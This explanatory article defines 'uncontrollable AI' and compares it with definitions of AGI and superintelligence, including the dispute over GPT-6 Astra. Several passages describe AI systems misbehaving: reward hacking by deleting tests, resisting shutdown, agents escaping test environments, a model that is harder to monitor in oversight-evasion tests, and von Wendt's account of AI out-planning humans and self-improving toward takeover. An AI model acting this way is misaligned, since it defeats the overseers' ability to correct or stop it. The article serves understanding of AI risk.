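# Uncontrollable AI and how its risks differ from those of AGI and superintelligence

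## AI agents, alignment and control

Uncontrollable AI is an AI system that can get round or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or limit its actions. The German writer Karl von Wendt proposed the term in 2022. Warnings about catastrophic AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Both terms compare a machine's abilities with a person's, but a machine is uncontrollable only relative to the people trying to stop it. In principle, a system could therefore be uncontrollable without being very intelligent, and a very intelligent system could still be controllable.

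Researchers disagree about how much it matters to distinguish uncontrollable AI from AGI and superintelligence. If only an extremely capable system could defeat determined human opposition, the new term describes much the same systems as the older ones. If a weaker system could do it, AGI is the wrong milestone for deciding when to worry, and laws that mention only superintelligence may not cover the danger.

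### Models and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually produce one by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, such as drafting a contract, translating a poem and finding the bug in a payroll program, while a narrow system does one kind of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, classifies self-driving car software as narrow.

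An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. If asked to cut a company's computing bill, a chatbot lists suggestions, while an agent logs in, finds the idle servers, shuts them down and checks the next morning that nothing broke. Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model inside a loop. The model generates an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates the next action. Casper and Mindermann include in their definition that an agent adapts when a step's outcome is uncertain and may delegate work to other agents.

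Agency comes in degrees. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing scheme with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A thermostat is highly autonomous, since nobody approves its decisions, but it scores close to zero on the other three.

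### What agents can do in late 2026

Anyone who pictures a chatbot will underestimate the systems at issue. The most widely cited measure of agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it there as the "50%-task-completion time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers first work out how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, most of it software work. They run the agent on the same tasks. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

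$P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Suppose $b$ is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The agent would then succeed on a third of 24-hour tasks and on four fifths of three-hour tasks. The horizon does not describe how long the agent itself runs, which is often much less.

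In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could finish tasks that take a person about that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

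The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the exact number of hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR's estimate for one model early in the year was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. Very long tasks are scarce, and researchers often have to guess how long a person would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also differ in difficulty. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going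 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents do worse where no automatic check exists. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, although the newest models had climbed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest on her institute's index, on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of everyday work tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Naam put it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI,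 less than one-thirtieth of what METR's chart would suggest.

An agent of late 2026 can often do several days of a programmer's work without help, yet may fail at a short assignment that depends on knowing what a colleague meant. This unevenness matters for control because an agent may be able to break into a server, a task with a checkable result, long before it can outmanoeuvre a government, where success is mostly not checkable.

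### Alignment and instrumental goals

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system pursues an outcome if its actions reliably push towards it, whether or not the system has wishes or feelings. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to get failing software through its tests, the agent is aligned with the programmer on this task if it repairs the software and misaligned if it deletes the tests.

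Misalignment can arise in training in at least two ways. In reward hacking, developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to exploit the error. For example, an agent might learn to delete the tests it is meant to pass. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. A delivery robot trained only in buildings with the mail room on the ground floor may learn to head for the ground floor, and nobody will notice until someone installs it in a building with the mail room upstairs. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because two different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

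Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a particular party's intentions, and point out that a system aligned with its developer may refuse a user's instructions. By the same definition, a system that faithfully helps a criminal is aligned with that criminal, so alignment in this sense does not guarantee good conduct.

Some goals, which researchers call instrumental, are useful for achieving almost any other goal. For example, an agent whose job is to keep a website online can't restart the site after a crash if someone has switched the agent off, so staying on serves its task even though nobody mentioned its survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would have reason to preserve themselves, since continued existence lets them act for those goals later. Similar reasoning applies to acquiring resources and resisting interference.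 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for agents that learn from rewards, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which is one way of seeking power.

The argument from instrumental goals applies only to systems that are consistently goal-directed, and much current software is not. Turner's theorem describes optimal behaviour, but trained systems are seldom optimal at anything. An agent with a reason to resist shutdown may also have a stronger reason not to, for instance when resistance is likely to fail and would prevent it from finishing its task. Even with these limits, an ordinary goal can be enough to make a system resist correction, without malice or explicit instruction.

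### Control without alignment

Control concerns what people can still do about a system once it exists. Casper and Mindermann use the term to mean monitoring the system and intervening where needed. According to Uuk and colleagues, alignment with the developer is sufficient but not necessary for control.

They call alignment sufficient because a perfectly aligned system will do what its developers intend, including when they want to correct it. This assumes the developers intend it to remain correctable. If they had asked only for a system that protects patients' lives, and it calculated that a proposed shutdown would kill some patients, that objective would give it a reason to disobey. Developers who want an aligned system they can shut down therefore have to include accepting shutdown in what they align it to.

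Alignment is not necessary for control, because outside safeguards may contain a system whose goals are wrong. Banks, for example, count the tills and require two keys for the vault to limit the damage a dishonest cashier can do. Safeguards for an AI agent include a sealed computing environment, permissions that cover only its current task, and a monitor that checks each action and can halt the run. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt have argued for designing such safeguards on the assumption that the system is trying to defeat them.

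Researchers disagree about whether any safeguards would be enough for a highly capable AI system. Uuk and colleagues caution that safeguards that work for one system may not work for a more capable one. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand or verify the oversight.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control over an AI system. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally, which is unsafe because doing so can be disastrous or even impossible, as with the order "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person meant. Under delegated control, it does what it judges people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Each successive kind makes the system less likely to respond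 foolishly to a command but leaves more of the decision to the system.

The distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) matters throughout this subject. A system that could disable its monitor but never tries poses a different problem from one that constantly tries and fails. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on capabilities, partly because there is still little research on propensities, and partly because they want to know what near-future models could do, whether or not guardrails would stop them.

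### Why goals and intelligence can vary independently

Most researchers who worry about misaligned AI reject the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise and would see for itself that harming people is wrong. Casper and Mindermann define intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals", which leaves open what those goals are. A chess program's goal, for example, can be reversed without changing its skill. The program searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If the sign of the score is reversed, the same search, with the same speed and depth, picks moves that lead to defeat.

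Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Very simple programs are an exception, because they cannot represent a complicated goal such as justice. The main objection comes from philosophers who hold that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If they are right, a mind with that understanding could not stay indifferent to cruelty. A defender of the thesis can answer that an AI might still be superb at planning, engineering and persuasion while lacking whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths, and those abilities are enough to make it dangerous.

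According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent in principle, but they can still be correlated in practice. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, so the process that makes these models capable also shapes their goals. If the thesis is correct, a machine's intelligence is not evidence of either good or bad intentions, so the thesis does not predict that a superintelligence would be hostile.

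### Five test systems

If goals, intelligence and controllability can each vary, it helps to have cases in which they do. The following five are deliberately simple.

1. The worm is a program with no AI in it that copies itself from computer to computer through a security flaw. It follows a few fixed instructions, and its author has no way to call it back once it has spread.
2. The grid controller is a narrow program that runs a country's power grid, switching lines and power stations faster than human operators can follow. It can do nothing else, but the operators have forgotten how to run the grid by hand and would risk a blackout by turning it off.
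3. The escaped agents are a group of software agents that leave their test environment, as some did in 2026, and carry on working on other people's computers. They program about as well as the best public models of late 2026, and nobody told them to leave.
4. The obedient superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental work, and does what its owner tells it, including when the owner tells it to stop. The owner might be an elected government, a company or a dictator.
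5. The resistant superintelligence has the same abilities and pursues a goal that nobody intended. It works against every attempt to correct it or switch it off.

One way to tell whether a system is dangerous because it is intelligent or because nobody can stop it is to change one of those properties and leave the other alone. If the worm's owner had a working off switch, most of the danger would disappear, even though the worm would be as intelligent as before. The obedient superintelligence's owner can already switch it off, so a second off switch would not protect the people that owner means to harm. The resistant superintelligence is harder to classify because its intelligence may be the reason nobody can stop it. In that case, no one could make it stoppable without making it less intelligent.

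## How AGI and superintelligence are defined

Whether intelligence is what makes a machine unstoppable depends partly on how intelligence is defined, and researchers don't agree on a definition. The main definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ over which tasks count, which people the machine has to match or surpass, and by how much. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

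### Outdoing the cleverest people

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, an idea now known as the intelligence explosion. His definition compares the machine with individuals, so a machine that met it might still be less capable than a large organisation. Anyone trying to stop a dangerous machine would probably be working in such an organisation.

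Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition allows for a few weak spots but excludes a chess program, however well it plays. Bostrom did not require the machine to be conscious or to work in any particular way. It could think much as a person does but far faster, combine many lesser minds, or think better than a person. Neither Good nor Bostrom specified how far the machine must surpass humans.

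### Doing people's work

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in a paper about military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

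OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues think economic value is a useful measure but see two problems with it. Some abilities have no clear price, and a system that could do a job may produce no economic value because legal or social barriers keep it from being used. It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that it does not include them.

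A lot of money came to depend on how AGI is defined. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it was difficult to sign an agreement with Microsoft that depended on knowing when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Leaked documents reportedly showed that the contract defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) called this definition "rather more mercenary than highbrow".

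### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid for classifying AI systems rather than a single threshold for AGI. One axis is performance. Above the lowest levels, they measure it against adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. The other axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the grid date from 2023.

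| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
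| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 90th percentile on 51 tasks out of 100 would be an Expert AGI even if it failed the other 49. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead of a choice between narrow and general.

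Level 5 is also easier to reach than Bostrom's superintelligence. A machine slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify as Level 5, but it would not greatly exceed human performance, as Bostrom's definition requires.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. They borrowed the tests that psychologists use on people, and took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which is based on a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI.

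| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
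| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored lowest on memory storage. The test questions include "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?", which a colleague could easily answer. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable series, have since overtaken GPT-5, but as of August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

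Because the score is a sum, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage would score 90, though it might be much less useful than that score suggests. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness should count against the whole. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would have that effect. The model without memory storage would score zero, and so would GPT-5. Both methods require full marks in every ability for a perfect score, so they agree on what counts as AGI, but they give very different impressions of how close a model is to it.

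Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose their own list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would rank a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, producing a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a total score.

### Effects on society, and autonomy

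Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the concept in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Narrow systems could qualify if together they remade medicine and manufacturing, but an AGI never used outside the laboratory would not. The drawback of this definition is that people may recognise such a change only once it is well under way.

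Aguirre objects to the idea of "human-level" AI because people vary enormously in ability at any given mental task, and a machine will be far above them at some tasks while below them at others. He instead treats AGI as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks).

A system with only generality and intelligence is a broad and able adviser that waits for a person to act on its advice. One with only autonomy and intelligence is something like the grid controller among the five test systems, which acts alone and skilfully but only on the power grid. One with only autonomy and generality will attempt anything unsupervised and do most of it badly. Aguirre recommends building powerful "Tool AI" that does not combine all three properties and that its makers have engineered to stay controllable.

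Aguirre's "full" AGI would do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, which no single person can do, and superintelligence would go further. A system that barely reached Level 2 of the DeepMind grid would count as a "Competent AGI" there but fall far short of Aguirre's full AGI.

### A hard case

Suppose a model beats every living mathematician and programmer but does most other mental work about as well as an untrained adult. It forgets each conversation once it ends and often misjudges what people want. The mathematical part is plausible, since OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

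The model is weak in too many areas to be ultraintelligent in Good's sense or superintelligent in Bostrom's. It could still do much of what worried Good, since designing AI is largely mathematics and programming. In the DeepMind grid, it counts as a superhuman narrow system for mathematics and code, but only as an Emerging AGI overall.

An AI that is better than every mathematician could still score only 50 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, if it got full marks in mathematics, none in memory storage and half marks in the other eight abilities. That is 7 points less than GPT-5. Outperforming mathematicians would add no extra points because each ability is worth at most 10, and programming is not one of the ten abilities.

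OpenAI's charter could support either answer. Most jobs involve little mathematics or programming, so the model would not qualify if occupations were counted. But if it could write software that did many of the other jobs, someone could argue that it outperforms people at most valuable work. Aguirre would consider it not general enough. Karnofsky's definition might include it if it sped up science and engineering enough to transform the economy.

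### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026).

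Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and aims players must work out without instructions. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

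The gap between the two scores raises the question of what the scores measure. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a model together with its tools and surrounding software, since that is how people use it. They concede that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are more closed and predictable than the real world. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued in the same article that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge OpenAI's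 claim by. For instance, the meaning of the charter's phrase "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict, using a definition it had published in August 2025. That definition has AGI arriving in four stages, the first of which requires a system to build tools, learn and collaborate to a modest standard under close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first stage, although it does not retain what it learns after a session ends. Forrester also accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He had helped write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but in this dispute he relied on ten requirements from a bet. Forrester considers several of those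 requirements closer to superintelligence.

If Astra does lose what it learns after each session, it could not get full marks for memory storage, so it would not be AGI by the definition Marcus helped write. It probably falls short of the charter's definition too, given that a later version did not meet Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's tests. Forrester and Walsh could both accept these findings without changing their minds, because they use different thresholds. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

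### Ability and control

None of the definitions above includes a test of whether people can stop the system. The obedient superintelligence and the resistant one have the same abilities, so both are ultraintelligent by Good's standard, reach Level 5 and would score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The worm, which nobody can call back, is at Level 0. Von Wendt meant the term "uncontrollable AI" to fill this gap.

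The charter and Aguirre's account come closer than the others because they include autonomy. But acting without direction is different from resisting it, since an agent may work alone for a week and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. Aguirre believes that AI combining all three properties at a superhuman level would be inherently uncontrollable, but he argues that this follows from the properties and does not make it part of the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure autonomous action. Burnell and colleagues call a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, critical to deciding whether to deploy it, but they leave a full account of them out of their framework.

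The Astra launch included information about control that was irrelevant to the AGI dispute. Fried reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. That result matters for judging whether people could catch the model misbehaving, but it would not change the model's place on any of these scales.

Politicians sometimes define superintelligence by both its ability and its lack of human control. On the day of Astra's release, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which he described as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A system that was smarter than any human but obeyed people might not count as a superintelligence under this description.

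### AGI as a basis for rules

Some critics think AGI is the wrong thing for governments to watch for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities arrive unevenly, so there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, and that a system could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends basing policy on three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote it and published the 100-point definition seven months later. The two positions are compatible, since AGI may be worth measuring even if laws should not depend on it.

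OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the criticism. According to Fried, the company slowed the release to add safety testing after it found that the model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could decide to slow the release without settling whether Astra was AGI.

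The term "AGI" is also vague. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists avoid it because nobody can measure AGI, while others suspect that companies like the term for that reason. If a law applied only to AGI without defining it, a company could tell its investors that it had built AGI and then deny this to the regulator.

The best argument for defining AGI by a system's abilities is that developers can test them before the system does any harm. Morris and colleagues insist that a system that can do the required tasks in the laboratory is AGI, even if no one ever deploys it. By contrast, people can be certain that AI is transformative only after it has changed society, and the most conclusive proof that they cannot stop a system is a failed attempt to stop it. Defining levels of ability can also give legislators a basis for acting early. In the House of Lords' *Superintelligent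 AI Debate* of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko used the DeepMind grid to argue that the next generation of models would probably reach Level 2. He asked the British government to consult on regulating general AI, including whether to compel companies to submit their models for safety testing.

This reply is right about timing, but it supports testing for specific dangerous abilities just as well as testing for AGI. A laboratory can measure a model's hacking skill without measuring its unrelated abilities. A general measure is useful mainly against dangers nobody has listed, since a system that matches skilled adults at most mental work may well have a dangerous ability that no one tested for.

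Early tests can also mislead. A regulator who saw only Astra's result under ARC Prize's standard set-up would not have known that the same model could score 99.9% with better support. Regulators also have to test a model's enclosure as well as its abilities, because the danger from a given level of hacking skill may depend on how well the enclosure is built.

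## What makes an AI uncontrollable

People worried about machines they could not stop long before anyone defined AGI. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to whole societies, traces the worry to fiction, starting with Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Scientists took it up after the Second World War.

### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing discussed the control of intelligent machines in two BBC radio talks in 1951, and in both the problem begins when machines become cleverer than people. In one talk he asked where people would be if a machine came to think "more intelligently than we do". Von Wendt quotes this line but not the next, in which Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled. In the other talk Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could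 sharpen one another's wits, so at some stage people should expect them "to take control".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that speed alone could make people lose control of a machine no cleverer than they were, because it may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared its operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An off switch does not help operators who don't know when to press it. One of his examples was a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

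Von Wendt also quotes Wiener on machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, but he leaves out the middle of the sentence, where Wiener gives the reason. The action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in. Unlike Wiener's machine, the one von Wendt has in mind works against people.

### A conflict over what happens

Von Wendt writes science fiction and children's books under the pen name Karl Olsberg. In 2022 he published *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, an introduction for politicians and for scientists in other fields, along with a companion post explaining his choice of words.

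Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it can circumvent or counter "nearly all human measures" to correct its decisions or block its actions, for instance by switching it off. For example, a system might plan actions to change the world from its current state to one that some people do not want. If those people try to stop the system and it still gets round their attempts and reaches that state, it is uncontrollable by his definition.

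The general version is better because winning a single conflict shows only that particular people failed once. A chatbot that gets past a badly written filter has overcome human opposition, but its owner can still delete it. A system might also resist every attempt to stop it and still fail to reach its goal because the goal was impossible.

Von Wendt was inconsistent about how many measures the system has to defeat. He wrote "nearly all" in the definition, but "most" later in the same post and in the companion post. *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues, 2023) uses "all human interventions". This may only be loose phrasing, but it changes which systems count. "Most" is too weak, because if people have ten ways to stop a system, any one of which would be enough, a system that can defeat six of them has defeated most, and people can still stop it with any of the other four.

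"Nearly all" is stricter, but a similar problem remains. If a system can defeat nine of ten measures, people are still in control when the tenth is a button on the wall, but not in any useful sense when it is cutting off a continent's electricity. "All" would exclude almost every system, since people could in principle destroy every computer on Earth. Asking whether people have any measure left that they could carry out in time, with consequences they would accept, is more useful than counting measures.

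### The game of dominance

Von Wendt describes the conflict as a "game of dominance", in which the winner forces its decisions on the loser. He thinks an AI need not be superintelligent to win, because it needs only enough skill and knowledge to beat the people opposing it in the situation at hand. He expects skill at manipulating people to matter a lot, and the ability to move around or handle tools to matter less. Computers also start with some advantages, including faster decisions and better memory.

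To become uncontrollable, an AI must be able to plan. It compares its model of the world with its goal and chooses actions that should achieve that goal. It then carries them out by controlling machines or influencing people, and revises the plan based on the results.

Companies play a version of the same game against governments, according to von Wendt. A firm that faces new environmental rules may lobby against them, support friendlier parties or move its factories abroad. Companies often win temporarily or partially, but sometimes they lose, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

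Von Wendt also points out that AI has mastered many games that once seemed beyond it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times, and no system can practise fighting a government that way. Wiener saw the same problem with machines that might direct a nuclear war. Fighting enough real nuclear wars to train one would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers would have to use a war game, and the machine might learn to win on points at the cost of national survival. An AI trained on simulated conflicts with people could be similarly bad at real ones, although it could practise some parts realistically, such as breaking into computers.

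### Strategic awareness

A planner that leaves itself out of its model of the world has no reason to protect itself. Von Wendt therefore treats strategic awareness as central, describing it as an AI's recognition that it is part of its own plan and that its decisions can affect it. He stresses that this requires no consciousness or feelings. In 2023 he suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 arguably showed early signs of strategic awareness.

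He took the term from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which used it in a more specific sense. For Carlsmith, a system is strategically aware if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses this alongside situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system can have one without the other. For example, an agent might work out that it is in a test but not know what it could gain by taking over the tester's computer.

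Von Wendt goes too far in saying that strategic awareness "automatically" leads an AI to resist being switched off, protect its goal from changes, seek power and improve itself. An agent that will finish its task in ten minutes, for example, has little use for more power. Carlsmith says only that suitably strategic and intelligent agents would have such incentives by default, and he treats this as a hypothesis to examine.

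The definition does not mention strategic awareness, so a system without it could still qualify if it were extremely hard to stop. Von Wendt uses strategic awareness to explain how an AI would come to fight back. Evidence of it in a model is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show whether people could stop the model.

### Four hypotheses

Von Wendt's case for concern has four parts, beginning with the hypothesis that certain kinds of AI are uncontrollable.

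His second hypothesis is that an uncontrollable AI with the wrong goal poses an existential risk: it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argues that a system that keeps winning conflicts will eventually control all the important resources and will disregard whatever its goal leaves out. If the goal does not include protecting the climate, for example, the system might build so many computers that the planet becomes too hot for people.

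The third is that nobody knows how to write a goal that rules this out. People at the start of the industrial age did not know that carbon dioxide would matter, so they could not have known to account for it in a goal. Values also change, as they did over slavery. Developers can't fix such omissions later in an uncontrollable AI, as they can in an ordinary program, so the goal has to be right the first time and stay right.

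Finally, von Wendt thinks uncontrollable AI may be technically possible before 2040. Surveys available in 2022 gave AGI a chance of roughly 25% by then, and he took this as probably a lower bound for uncontrollable AI, which might need fewer abilities. The step requires another assumption. Let $A$ be the arrival of AGI by 2040, and $U$ the possibility of uncontrollable AI by the same date. Then

$P(U) \ge P(A) \times P(U \mid A)$

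The lower bound is 25% only if AGI is certain to make uncontrollable AI possible. If the chance of that were 40%, the surveys would support a lower bound of 10%.

There is also a gap between the first two hypotheses. The definition is about beating particular opponents in a particular situation, but a threat to all of humanity requires a system that beats everyone, repeatedly. An AI might outwit one company's security staff for a month without gaining access to a power station. Von Wendt fills the gap with self-improvement. A system that acquires computing power and rewrites its own code would keep getting better at beating its opponents until it became superintelligent. In his account, a system can escape control without being superintelligent, but his explanation of how the escape could end in catastrophe relies on superintelligence.

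### The case against the older terms

Von Wendt's companion post gives four reasons to stop talking about AGI and superintelligence.

One is that the terms are vague, so two people can use them to mean different things, and vague problems are easy to ignore. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra supports this. His own term is vague in other ways, though, because it doesn't specify how many measures the system must defeat, or whose. Its advantage is that testers can break it down into narrower questions with clear answers, such as whether a model can get out of a given enclosure.

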